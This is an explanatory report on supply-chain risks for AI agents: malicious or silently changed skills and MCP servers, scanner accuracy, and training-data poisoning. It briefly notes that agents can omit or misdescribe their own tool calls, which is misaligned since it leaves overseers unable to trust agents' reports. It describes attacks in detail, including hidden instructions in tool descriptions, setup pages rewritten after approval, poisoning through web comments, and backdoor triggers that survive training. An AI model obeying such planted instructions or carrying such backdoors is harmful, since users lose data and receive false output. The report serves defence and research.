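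Nobody appears to have published a count of confirmed malicious MCP servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected 67,057 servers from five public registries in mid-2025. It found that the registries did not vet submissions and that attackers could have taken over many of the servers.

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) copied the protocol's own public registry in August 2026, which listed 21,643 servers, and scanned the code of 14,353. The scanner flagged a serious weakness in 11.1% of those scanned. Kraishan then checked 414 findings by hand to measure the false alarms and lowered the estimate to about 7.6%. The most common weakness was that a server accepted requests from anyone on the network without checking who sent them, which is usually a sign of carelessness.

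Malicious servers are harder to count than malicious skills. When a server runs on its supplier's computers, a researcher can see its tool descriptions and replies but not its code, and the server could act harmlessly during tests. Chu describes a server that steals data through instructions hidden in its tool descriptions and looks the same to an agent as a legitimate one. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that in June a self-spreading program infected MCP-themed packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python libraries, and targeted the access keys of AI coding assistants.

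### Cloned skills that turned malicious

A skill can also be harmless when people first install it and malicious a week later. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, a report by the security company Zenity Labs, describes an attacker who copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a nearly identical name. The copies appeared on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. From 5 July 2026 people installed copies that matched the originals, but on 11 July the attacker added a setup guide that led agents to download and run a program that searched more than 100 places where developers keep login keys.

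Zenity found the campaign on 1 August, when it ran a large batch of skills in a test environment to prepare for a conference talk. Vercel and GitHub removed everything within 12 hours of hearing about it. By then the registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs.

That number is a poor guide to how many people lost data. It is a total for several related skills, and one person can install each of them many times. Anyone who installed before 11 July got a clean copy, and the added instructions mattered only when an agent needed to install or start Paperclip. Zenity says it does not know how many victims there were. It also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

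The same attacker twice uploaded malicious libraries to PyPI that month. Outside researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks and repeatedly appeared on the list of trending skills. This is only one case, but it suggests that far fewer people were watching the skill registry.

### AIR's harmless test

The security company AIR set out to show that an early check offers little protection if the author can change something later. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill for building web pages with a Google design tool. The maintainers of a well-known collection of 156 skills accepted it after a few days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram to people in marketing and sales. Every scanner AIR tried, including those of Cisco and NVIDIA, passed the skill because the package contained nothing malicious. But its instructions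 sent the agent to a web page that AIR owned for the setup steps.

Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR rewrote the page. Agents that followed the new steps ran a script that sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR says the script reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed that number, and AIR was about to launch its own marketplace for skills. The scanners' weakness is well established. They checked only the files in the package, and Trail of Bits, another security firm, had got past several of them three weeks earlier.

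### Fixed versions that still changed

A component can change after review even when no one is malicious and its publisher is careful. Zorz describes tests by James Lagermann of the security company Corelight, who looked at MCP servers on an administrator's computer in the company's lab. The settings pinned each server to one exact release, but over five weeks one server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the encryption library.

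The version number locked the server's own code but not the 60 or so libraries it depended on. The program that started the server fetched those libraries from PyPI again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment, and it ignored the server author's list of exact versions. Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two suppliers' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation method would also fetch new dependencies from a public registry.

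The danger is that nobody had decided to accept the new versions. Lagermann does not report that any of them were malicious, and some probably fixed security flaws. But the servers on that computer could reach 11 management systems, including the company's firewall, and a single hijacked library would have had the same access.

The servers themselves also commonly change. Among the servers in Kraishan's census with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so silently. More worryingly, 4.2% had moved to a different host while keeping the same name in the registry, and the protocol does not notify existing users. Most of these changes are presumably ordinary development, but a user cannot distinguish a company that changed its hosting provider from a stranger who took over its name.

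### How drug law handles changes

Under section 314.70 of the US drug regulations, a drug company needs the FDA's approval before it ships an approved medicine with a major change, which normally includes a change to the formula, even to an inactive ingredient. For a moderate change, the company must notify the FDA and usually wait 30 days. It can report minor changes in its annual report. Under these rules, if Massengill had held an approval for an elixir made with a safe solvent, it would have had to go back to the FDA before switching to diethylene glycol (DEG).

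The rule relies on companies to report their own changes. That works reasonably well when the FDA knows who makes each medicine, can inspect the factory and can withdraw the approval. It did not help when traders secretly substituted DEG for glycerin. The publisher of a skill may be a week-old GitHub account, and someone who steals a publisher's account will not report the changes they make. Proposals for AI components therefore mostly rely on the user's own software to detect changes.

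### Signatures and fingerprints

A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody else has altered it since, but not that the file is safe. The attacker in Zenity's case owned the account that published the clones, and could have validly signed both the clean and malicious versions.

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. Changing one letter of the file changes the string, so a computer can check whether the file it is about to run is the one someone reviewed. A developer can also record a fingerprint for every dependency. The table shows which of the changes described above each method would reveal to someone who had approved the earlier version.

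| What changed after review | Publisher's signature | Fingerprint of the package | Fingerprints of the package and its dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher altered the skill (Zenity's case) | no | yes | yes |
| The server fetched newer libraries (Corelight's tests) | no | no | yes |
| The publisher rewrote an outside web page (AIR's test) | no | no | no |
| The supplier rewrote a server on its own computers | no | no | no |

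Fingerprints fail in AIR's test because the package never changed. Reviewers could refuse any skill that takes instructions from an outside page, or the host program could block connections the skill had not declared. For MCP servers, Kraishan recommends that client programs hold each server to the version the user accepted. That would reveal a new tool description or a new address, but not new code behind an unchanged description.

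### Reviewing every update

Shen, Feng and colleagues built a system called SIGIL that combines fingerprints with review (*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, 2026).

1. A developer submits a skill, and the registry calculates an identifier from its contents, its developer, its previous version and the time.
2. At least five reviewers examine the skill by whatever method they like and vote. In the suggested settings, the registry accepts it if 60% of the votes say it is safe, with more weight for reviewers who have a good record.
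3. The registry stores the skill or its fingerprint, along with a list of the tools and data it may use.
4. Whenever an agent asks for the skill, a loading program compares the contents with the record and refuses to load anything that has changed.
5. An update gets a new identifier and a new review. The old version stays in use until the new one passes.

The researchers tested SIGIL with 1,079 real skills. It was 95.1% accurate on skills that their publishers changed after approval, and it blocked every skill tampered with on the user's own computer. The reviewers approved 1.5% of the malicious skills. Looking up a skill in the registry took 52 to 158 milliseconds, which a user would hardly notice.

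Paying reviewers costs more than the computing. The developer pays a fee that rises with the length of the skill, and many people who publish free skills as a hobby might not bother. Shen and colleagues calculate that honest reviewing pays best in the long run, but the payment rules still give a reviewer who alone notices a well-hidden attack a reason to keep quiet. A reviewer who votes against the majority loses a deposit worth twice the basic reward, and gets compensation only if a later investigation proves the majority wrong. The reviewer then also gains standing, but Shen and colleagues admit that the money may not cover the loss.

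The most serious drawback is that security fixes arrive late. When a skill's author fixes a security flaw, SIGIL keeps the flawed version in use until reviewers approve the fix. Corelight met the same problem when it froze five MCP servers by recording a fingerprint for every package. Over the next two weeks, people's assistants started those servers 457 times with the same list of installed packages every time. But in one server, 40 packages were already older on the first day than the versions the usual method would have fetched, and some of those packages mattered for security. Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked for known vulnerabilities every night and updated the next morning, which takes more work than most hobbyists will do.

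Drug law has a faster route for some changes that make a medicine safer. A company can add a stronger label warning or a stricter manufacturing test and ship the product as soon as the FDA receives the notice. A skill registry could treat security fixes the same way. But attackers would then describe their changes as security fixes, as the ClawHavoc uploaders disguised malware as automatic updaters.

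Reviewers could save time by reading only what has changed. The attacker who copied the presentation skill added three lines and one script to a file of 484 lines, so a reviewer who compared the copy with the original would have had very little to check. This method would help much less with a large library, where a single update can change thousands of lines.

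## Unchecked data and bought-in models

A fingerprint can prove that a dataset or set of model weights is the one somebody reviewed, but this helps little if the reviewer could not have seen the flaw. Flaws in data are often hard to see, and they are harder to remove once a model has learned from them.

### From a page of text to the weights

To train a language model, a program compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. It repeats this for billions of tokens. A single document changes many weights, each of which also reflects millions of other documents.

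Developers usually train language models in two stages. Pretraining uses an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples to teach the model how to behave, including which requests to refuse.

Deleting a bad document from the training collection does not fix a model that has already learned from it, whereas a user can get rid of a faulty skill by deleting it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the repair may mean training a new model from scratch. Nobody could take the diethylene glycol (DEG) out of a bottle of elixir either, but mixing a new batch of medicine costs far less than pretraining a model.

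### How few documents it takes

Anthropic points out that anyone can publish web text that might end up in a model's training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that data, perhaps 0.1%. That is a huge amount of text for a large model, so large models seemed fairly safe.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models more text, as is normal practice. Each model's data also contained 100, 250 or 500 documents planted to teach it a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, the model was supposed to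 write nonsense after a certain phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor's success depended on the number of planted examples, and training on more than 20 times as much clean text did not weaken their effect. The models wrote normally without the trigger phrase, so a tester who did not know it would probably have noticed nothing.

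Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but planted examples in which it complied when a trigger was present. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how well the backdoor worked. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

Writing nonsense is simple to learn, and a more complicated backdoor might need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that companies do before release. A different backdoor, which switched a model's language from English to German, slowly weakened when they kept training the model on clean text. The constant number also may not apply to other kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how much planted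 text worsened a model's predictions of ordinary text, and found that the effect depended on the model's size and how far its training had progressed.

### Getting past the filters

Souly and colleagues put the documents into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to get them past the software that collects and cleans web pages. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of doing that through public comment sections.

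Researchers examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of those pages to plain text. Of the pages that still contained planted text, 5.5% passed one developer's filters for length, language and quality. Together, these figures imply that planted text would reach the final data from 0.13% of all pages. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Advertisements would not work, because Common Crawl saves a page before its adverts load.

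The researchers posted nothing on real websites, some of which would block automated comments, so the true chance may be lower. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

Graf and colleagues then trained small models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the comments made up 0.001% of the training tokens, the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations and safety examples shrank the gap from 11 percentage points to about 2. Larger models generally kept less of the bias than smaller ones, which is somewhat reassuring about mild biases like this.

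In November 2024, the web archive Common Crawl held 37 English-language articles from the Pravda network, a group of sites that spread Russian propaganda. A year later it held about 40,000, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). DFRLab expects these articles to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Nobody has yet measured such an effect from them, and they are a tiny share of the archive's billions of pages.

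### False medical text and good exam scores

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced small parts of The Pile, a popular public training dataset, with medical misinformation. They used an older OpenAI model to write false articles that looked like research papers. According to TechSpot, the articles covered general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The researchers trained models on the altered data, had them complete short passages on medical subjects, and read hundreds of the completions to judge whether they could harm a patient.

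When the researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on a subject, the models wrote more harmful passages about the targeted topics, and also about medical topics that the researchers had left alone. Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper's finding that even replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. That took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

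The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. The paper's supplement helps explain why. The benchmarks offer fixed choices, such as the possible answers to a medical exam question, and the researchers recorded which choice the model rated most likely. The harm appeared in text the models wrote freely, which the benchmarks do not test.

Most of the models had only 1.3 billion weights, and models that small may do little better than guess on medical exams, so their scores have little room to fall. But *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for the much more capable GPT-4o. Versions that researchers fine-tuned on poisoned medical data scored about the same on three medical benchmarks as versions fine-tuned on clean data.

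According to TechSpot, Alber and colleagues tried to repair their models with further instruction training and better prompts, but neither worked. Fine-tuning worked better for Graf and colleagues, but they measured a slight preference between companies, and false statements in free text may be harder to remove. Alber and colleagues succeeded by checking the output instead. Their program breaks a passage into individual medical claims and looks each one up in a database of about 416,000 known relationships, such as between a drug and a disease. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, though the accuracy score they report implies that about one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless.

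Misinformation also gets into training data without an attacker. The supplement classes Common Crawl and several other parts of The Pile as vulnerable because nobody systematically checks what people post there. Even PubMed, the US government's database of medical research, includes papers recommending treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out answers that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining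 lists. The student then named cats as its favourite animal far more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it generates. Because the student starts from the same weights, changes that help it imitate those numbers can also make it favour cats. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this mathematically. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that one small enough training step on anything the teacher generates moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The proof requires the two models to share their original weights.

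Besides a harmless fondness for cats, Cloud and colleagues passed misalignment, a tendency to act against what people want, from one model to another. This matters because developers often train one model on another's output.

Work from 2026 confirms the effect but finds it unreliable. Egan and colleagues reproduced it with seven new kinds of task. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found it in ordinary prose that a biased model had paraphrased faithfully. A student model's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18 when the text contradicted the preference. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues tracked preferences during training in three families of models and saw them rise, reverse and sometimes fail to transfer.

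Nief and colleagues are the most sceptical. They found the effect only with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they did not see it in Llama 3.1. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt matched the one used in training and in 12.9% when they removed the prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

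These are good reasons to doubt that hidden preferences spread widely between models. But the problem remains for developers who use LoRA, a common choice because it is cheap. The effect also appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when they were fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not say which method it uses.

Egan and colleagues look for a hidden trait without knowing what it is. They fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher, then compare how the weights changed. A hidden trait should push the weights in much the same direction every time, even though the skills being learned differ from task to task. Exaggerating that shared change makes the trait come up in unrelated answers, where a person can notice it. The method requires access to the weights and several different datasets from the suspect teacher, so a single dataset downloaded from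 a stranger is not enough.

### Flavour, appearance and content

Massengill's checks missed the poison because DEG did not spoil the elixir's flavour or appearance. Similarly, the medical benchmarks missed the danger because they tested whether a model could answer multiple-choice exam questions, not what it wrote when it had no options to choose from. A suitable test was available in both cases. Massengill could have fed the elixir to rabbits, and Alber and colleagues found the harm by reading what the models wrote.

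The elixir is a looser comparison for subliminal learning. A chemist could find the DEG in the elixir, but a reviewer who read every list in Cloud and colleagues' experiment would have found nothing to object to. The trait appears only after a particular model has trained on many of the lists, and a student built on different weights may not pick it up, whereas DEG was poisonous to every patient who drank enough of it. A developer is more likely to find a hidden trait by testing the teacher, or by training a student and testing that, than by reading the data more carefully.

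Backdoors are a further departure from 1937, because a tester can question a model for weeks without happening on the trigger.

### Documents a model reads while working

Many companies connect a model to a collection of documents, such as manuals or medical guidelines, which it searches before answering. A false document in that collection can mislead the model just as false training data can, but it does not change the model's weights, so an operator who finds the document can delete it and the next search will not return it. The operator can also log which documents the model retrieved before each answer to trace a mistake to its source.

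That makes such a collection more like a tool than training data, unless an agent has already saved something from the false document in its memory. A reference collection also needs upkeep. Alber and colleagues' checking program relies on a database of medical relationships, and if that database were out of date, the program could flag correct new advice and approve old errors.

### Downloaded weights

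Downloaded weights carry the effects of the supplier's training data, and someone may also have altered them directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers planted false medical facts in a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, while its performance on other medical tasks held up. They confirmed the result with 1,025 false statements. Researchers have also shown that such a model can reach the public. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* mentions an altered version of GPT-J, an open model, that they posted on the model registry Hugging Face as a demonstration.

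Weights are only numbers, but the files that hold them can also contain code. Some older formats allow commands that run as soon as a program opens the file, and some models come with their own code, which the user must run to load them. A newer format called safetensors stores only the numbers and a description of their layout. This prevents an attack through the file itself, but the model can still have learned something false.

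### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have had a bad experience with a bought-in model that nobody had tampered with. In 2018, Epic Systems released a model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a fairly simple statistical formula that gave each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. About 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software in 2021.

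Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63.

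Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts for 18% of all patients, but only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors had recognised many of the missed cases themselves, so these patients did not necessarily go untreated. But the model also did little to help with cases doctors were slow to treat, identifying only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

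The two figures differ largely because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted sepsis as starting when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by recognising patients whose doctors already suspected an infection, when an alert was of little use. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients. Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

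Some hospitals got different results from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first model that ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

In 2022 Epic released a second version that uses a more flexible statistical method and lets each hospital adjust the model with its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems.

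| Version | Who tested it | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | Epic | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| First | Michigan researchers, 2021 | 0.63 |
| First | Four health systems, 2026 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Second | Epic | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Second | Four health systems, 2026 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

The second version did better at all four, and this time the outside results roughly matched Epic's own. It still raises many false alarms. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. It also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and this limit excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

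A hospital cannot rely on another hospital's alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases. All four systems had already adjusted the model to their own records, so the study does not show how well the model works without that step. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

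Unlike Massengill, Epic had tested its product. The hospitals mistakenly treated Epic's figure as evidence of how well the product would work on their own patients. Wong and colleagues note that health systems still commonly install such tools without testing them locally. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

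## What testing before use finds and misses

The hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis model could have tried it on their own records first, and Massengill could have tested its elixir on rabbits. The rabbit test was cheap and took days. The tester only had to see whether the animals fell ill, without understanding how diethylene glycol (DEG) damages a kidney. For an AI component, the nearest equivalent is to let an agent use it on a few realistic tasks with fake data and watch what happens, but most registries rely on cheaper checks.

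### Reading the listing

The quickest check is to spend a minute reading what the registry displays, such as the description, the author's other work and the number of downloads. This may expose a week-old account posing as a well-known company, but it reveals nothing about the code. Some registries offer little else. SkillsMP, for example, indexes over four million skill files and runs no scanner, according to Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*.

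Someone else can also take over a trusted author's account name. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 121 skills on two registries whose listings pointed to seven abandoned GitHub projects. A stranger could have registered the old account names and supplied new files under the existing listings. One of these skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the names to keep attackers from using them.

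Trusted authors make mistakes too. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for controlling Roku television devices, written by a known maintainer of OpenClaw. The skill is genuine, but it contains poorly disclosed ways to send commands through the messaging app Telegram, with no clear check on who is sending them.

### Scanning code and instructions

A scanner reads a package's files and lists its findings, often with a verdict. Some scanners search for fixed patterns, some have a language model read the files, and some do both. Pattern matching is fast. *SkillsMetric* (2026) reports using it to score the instruction files of 138,133 skills at 142 a second, which takes about 16 minutes. It flagged 1.75% of them, but the highest scores went mostly to legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners, that contain dangerous-looking commands.

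Many false alarms arise this way. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports that some rules flagged skills in its own library for password theft because they read their own access keys to log in to their own services. Yang and colleagues found rules that flagged an ordinary use of the word "ignore" as prompt injection. Scanners also let through attacks they have detected, because the language model rates a malicious instruction as minor or a later review stage dismisses it.

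A scanner's accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. On one set of real skills, Tencent's scanner scored 0.16 with one model and 0.79 with another, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

### Why ClawHub's scanners disagree

ClawHub runs three kinds of scanner on every skill. Koc and colleagues compared the scanners' results for 67,453 skills in a snapshot from 31 May 2026. ClawScan, an automatic reviewer, combined those results with information about each skill's origin. It rated 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious.

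| Scanner | What it examines | Share of all skills flagged | Share of "suspicious" skills flagged | Share of "malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | files, using about 70 antivirus engines | 7.8% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | patterns in code and text | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | instructions and declared abilities | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, just over half of ClawHub's catalogue, but 81.9% of those had a flag from only one scanner. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. The number of skills ClawHub would block therefore depends on how many scanners it requires to agree.

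The scanners' results differ mainly because they check for different things. VirusTotal detects known malware but cannot detect whether a written instruction gives an agent too much power. Static analysis finds dangerous commands but does not identify their purpose. SkillSpector's risk score reflects how much harm a skill could do, so it gave the top score of 100 to a skill that uses an existing login to copy the user's meeting notes. The skill's description discloses this, and ClawScan rated the skill clean.

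These figures measure agreement, not the scanners' accuracy. A language model produced the verdicts with access to the scanners' findings, so VirusTotal's 72.8% is partly circular. In a very small independent test, *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), VirusTotal caught one of 13 malicious skills across three categories of risk. Several ClawHub study researchers also work for the registry's foundation or for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector.

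There is good evidence that scanners differ in which skills they flag. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another registry, skills.sh. Between them, the scanners flagged 8,402 skills, but all five flagged only 33 of those.

### When false alarms outnumber true ones

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on skills with known labels. Cisco's skill-scanner, the best of those that registries use, missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. The best overall, skill-vetter, missed 7.0% and wrongly flagged 6.3%. At these error rates, most of the skills flagged in a registry where malicious skills are rare would be harmless.

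Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 160 are malicious. That is the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues found. The other 99,840 are harmless.

| | skill-scanner | skill-vetter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills caught | 152 | 149 |
| Malicious skills missed | 8 | 11 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 17,772 | 6,290 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.8% | 2.3% |

Even with the better scanner, about 42 of every 43 alarms are false. Each harmless skill has only a small chance of setting off an alarm, but there are 624 harmless skills for every malicious one.

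A scanner produces equal numbers of true and false alarms when the malicious share of the registry is f/(c + f), where c is the share of malicious skills it catches and f is the share of harmless skills it flags. This break-even point is 6.3% for skill-vetter and 15.8% for skill-scanner. Just after the ClawHavoc uploads, Koi found that 12% of ClawHub's skills were malicious. At that level, most of skill-vetter's alarms would have been right, but most of skill-scanner's would have been wrong.

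The figure of 160 is uncertain. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, and agreed that only 95 were. They judged 34 harmless and the other 28 risky or unclear. But Liu and colleagues estimated that they had missed about 80 attacks, so the two corrections roughly cancel out.

The scanners' error rates are uncertain too, because researchers wrote most of the malicious skills in the tests. Other tests have found more false alarms. In *SkillGate* (2026), two existing scanners flagged 261 and 756 of 1,500 harmless skills. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. Adding a small language model raised the number of false alarms to 40.

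Someone then has to sort the alarms. At the pace of Li and colleagues' manual review, sorting skill-scanner's 17,924 alarms would take more than ten person-months.

A second automatic check can shorten the list of flagged skills. Holzbauer and colleagues had a language model compare flagged skills with the software projects they came from, which often show why a skill needs a password or a network connection. Of 2,887 cases, 15 still looked suspicious. The check cost about one cent per skill, so running it on all 17,924 alarms would cost roughly $174. But the researchers had no list of known malicious skills, so they could not tell how many the check wrongly cleared. An attacker could also place a malicious skill in a convincing project. The check doesn't work for skills uploaded directly to ClawHub, because they have no project to compare against.

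### Running the component alone

Some behaviour appears only when a program runs. To detect it, Tan and colleagues planted marker text, checked whether MCP servers passed it on, and recorded attempts to reach the network. On 30 small programs whose behaviour they already knew, this method found the problem in 16 of the 18 that had one and raised no false alarms.

When the tools on 33 real servers were run, four servers showed network activity that their descriptions had not suggested. In one case, a tool for desktop settings tried to contact an outside computer. Another 14 servers declared network access but did not use it when run, so the test did not show how they would use it.

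Getting the servers to run was the hardest part. Of the 91 projects Tan and colleagues tried, 19 would not build, 31 would not start, and six failed or timed out when called. The scans that worked took a median of 3.2 seconds. For safety, the testing program also skipped the tools that can do the most damage, those whose names or descriptions suggested deleting, writing, installing or running something.

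A server that encrypts or summarises what it leaks would pass this test, because the marker text would no longer be recognisable. A server that misbehaves only with a real account or after a certain date would also pass.

### Running it in the finished system

Hao and Tan's method was closer to testing a drug on rabbits. They built three small systems with invented data, in which an agent handled email, documents or cryptocurrency. They gave the agent ordinary tasks along with hidden attacks and recorded every tool call. A program then checked the record for forbidden results, such as confidential text reaching an attacker's address. They used this record rather than the agent's own account because agents can omit or misdescribe their tool calls.

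They then fixed the servers until a code check that had found 29 problems found none. The attacks' success rate fell from 33.3% to zero in the email system and from 75% to 50% in the cryptocurrency system, but rose from 8.3% to 25% in the document system. Each comparison involved only 36 runs, so the rise could be chance, but the cryptocurrency and document systems were still unsafe after their servers passed the code check.

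In another trial, the researchers hid an attacker's address in a picture attached to a message, and the agent sent information to that address in all five runs. After they made the server check addresses, the agent still read the picture and sent its message, but never to the attacker. A scan of the server's files could not have shown the agent copying an address from a picture.

These tests used OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. Like the medical benchmarks, the method also depends on someone thinking of the right tasks and attacks. Koc and colleagues call this kind of testing the most accurate, but think it would be hard to do for a whole registry.

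### Outside evaluation

An outside evaluator with no product to sell repeats some of these tests on cases it chooses, so the supplier does not control the result. At Michigan, for example, Epic's sepsis model did much worse than in the company's own tests.

Makers of scanners can also choose their own test cases. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) reports that his scanner raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, but he had picked those skills to be clean. The best scanner that Yang and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless skills, but they did not test Bhardwaj's, so the two results are not directly comparable.

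Outside reviewers can also measure how reliable each type of alert is. Li and colleagues confirmed 95% of the alerts about installation instructions that download a script and immediately run it, but only 5.1% of the alerts about printed passwords. With these figures, a registry could act on the first type immediately and send the second for review.

This work is slow, and few people would pay to have it done for a free skill. An outsider may have access only to the published files. The result applies only to the version tested, so it would not have covered AIR's later change to its web page.

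### Safe tools in unsafe combinations

An agent with n tools can pair each one with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Larger groups also matter, and 100 tools make 161,700 groups of three.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, used a scanner to label what each of 1,520 real skills from ClawHub could do. They listed ten dangerous combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. On their own, 651 skills had none of these combinations. But in 47,075 (22%) of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills, the two skills together had at least one.

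Most of those flags were also false alarms. After a person reviewed a sample of 200, the researchers estimated that about 18% of the flagged pairs were real risks, which suggests that roughly 4% of all pairs are risky. At that rate, ten of these skills chosen at random would contain about two risky pairs.

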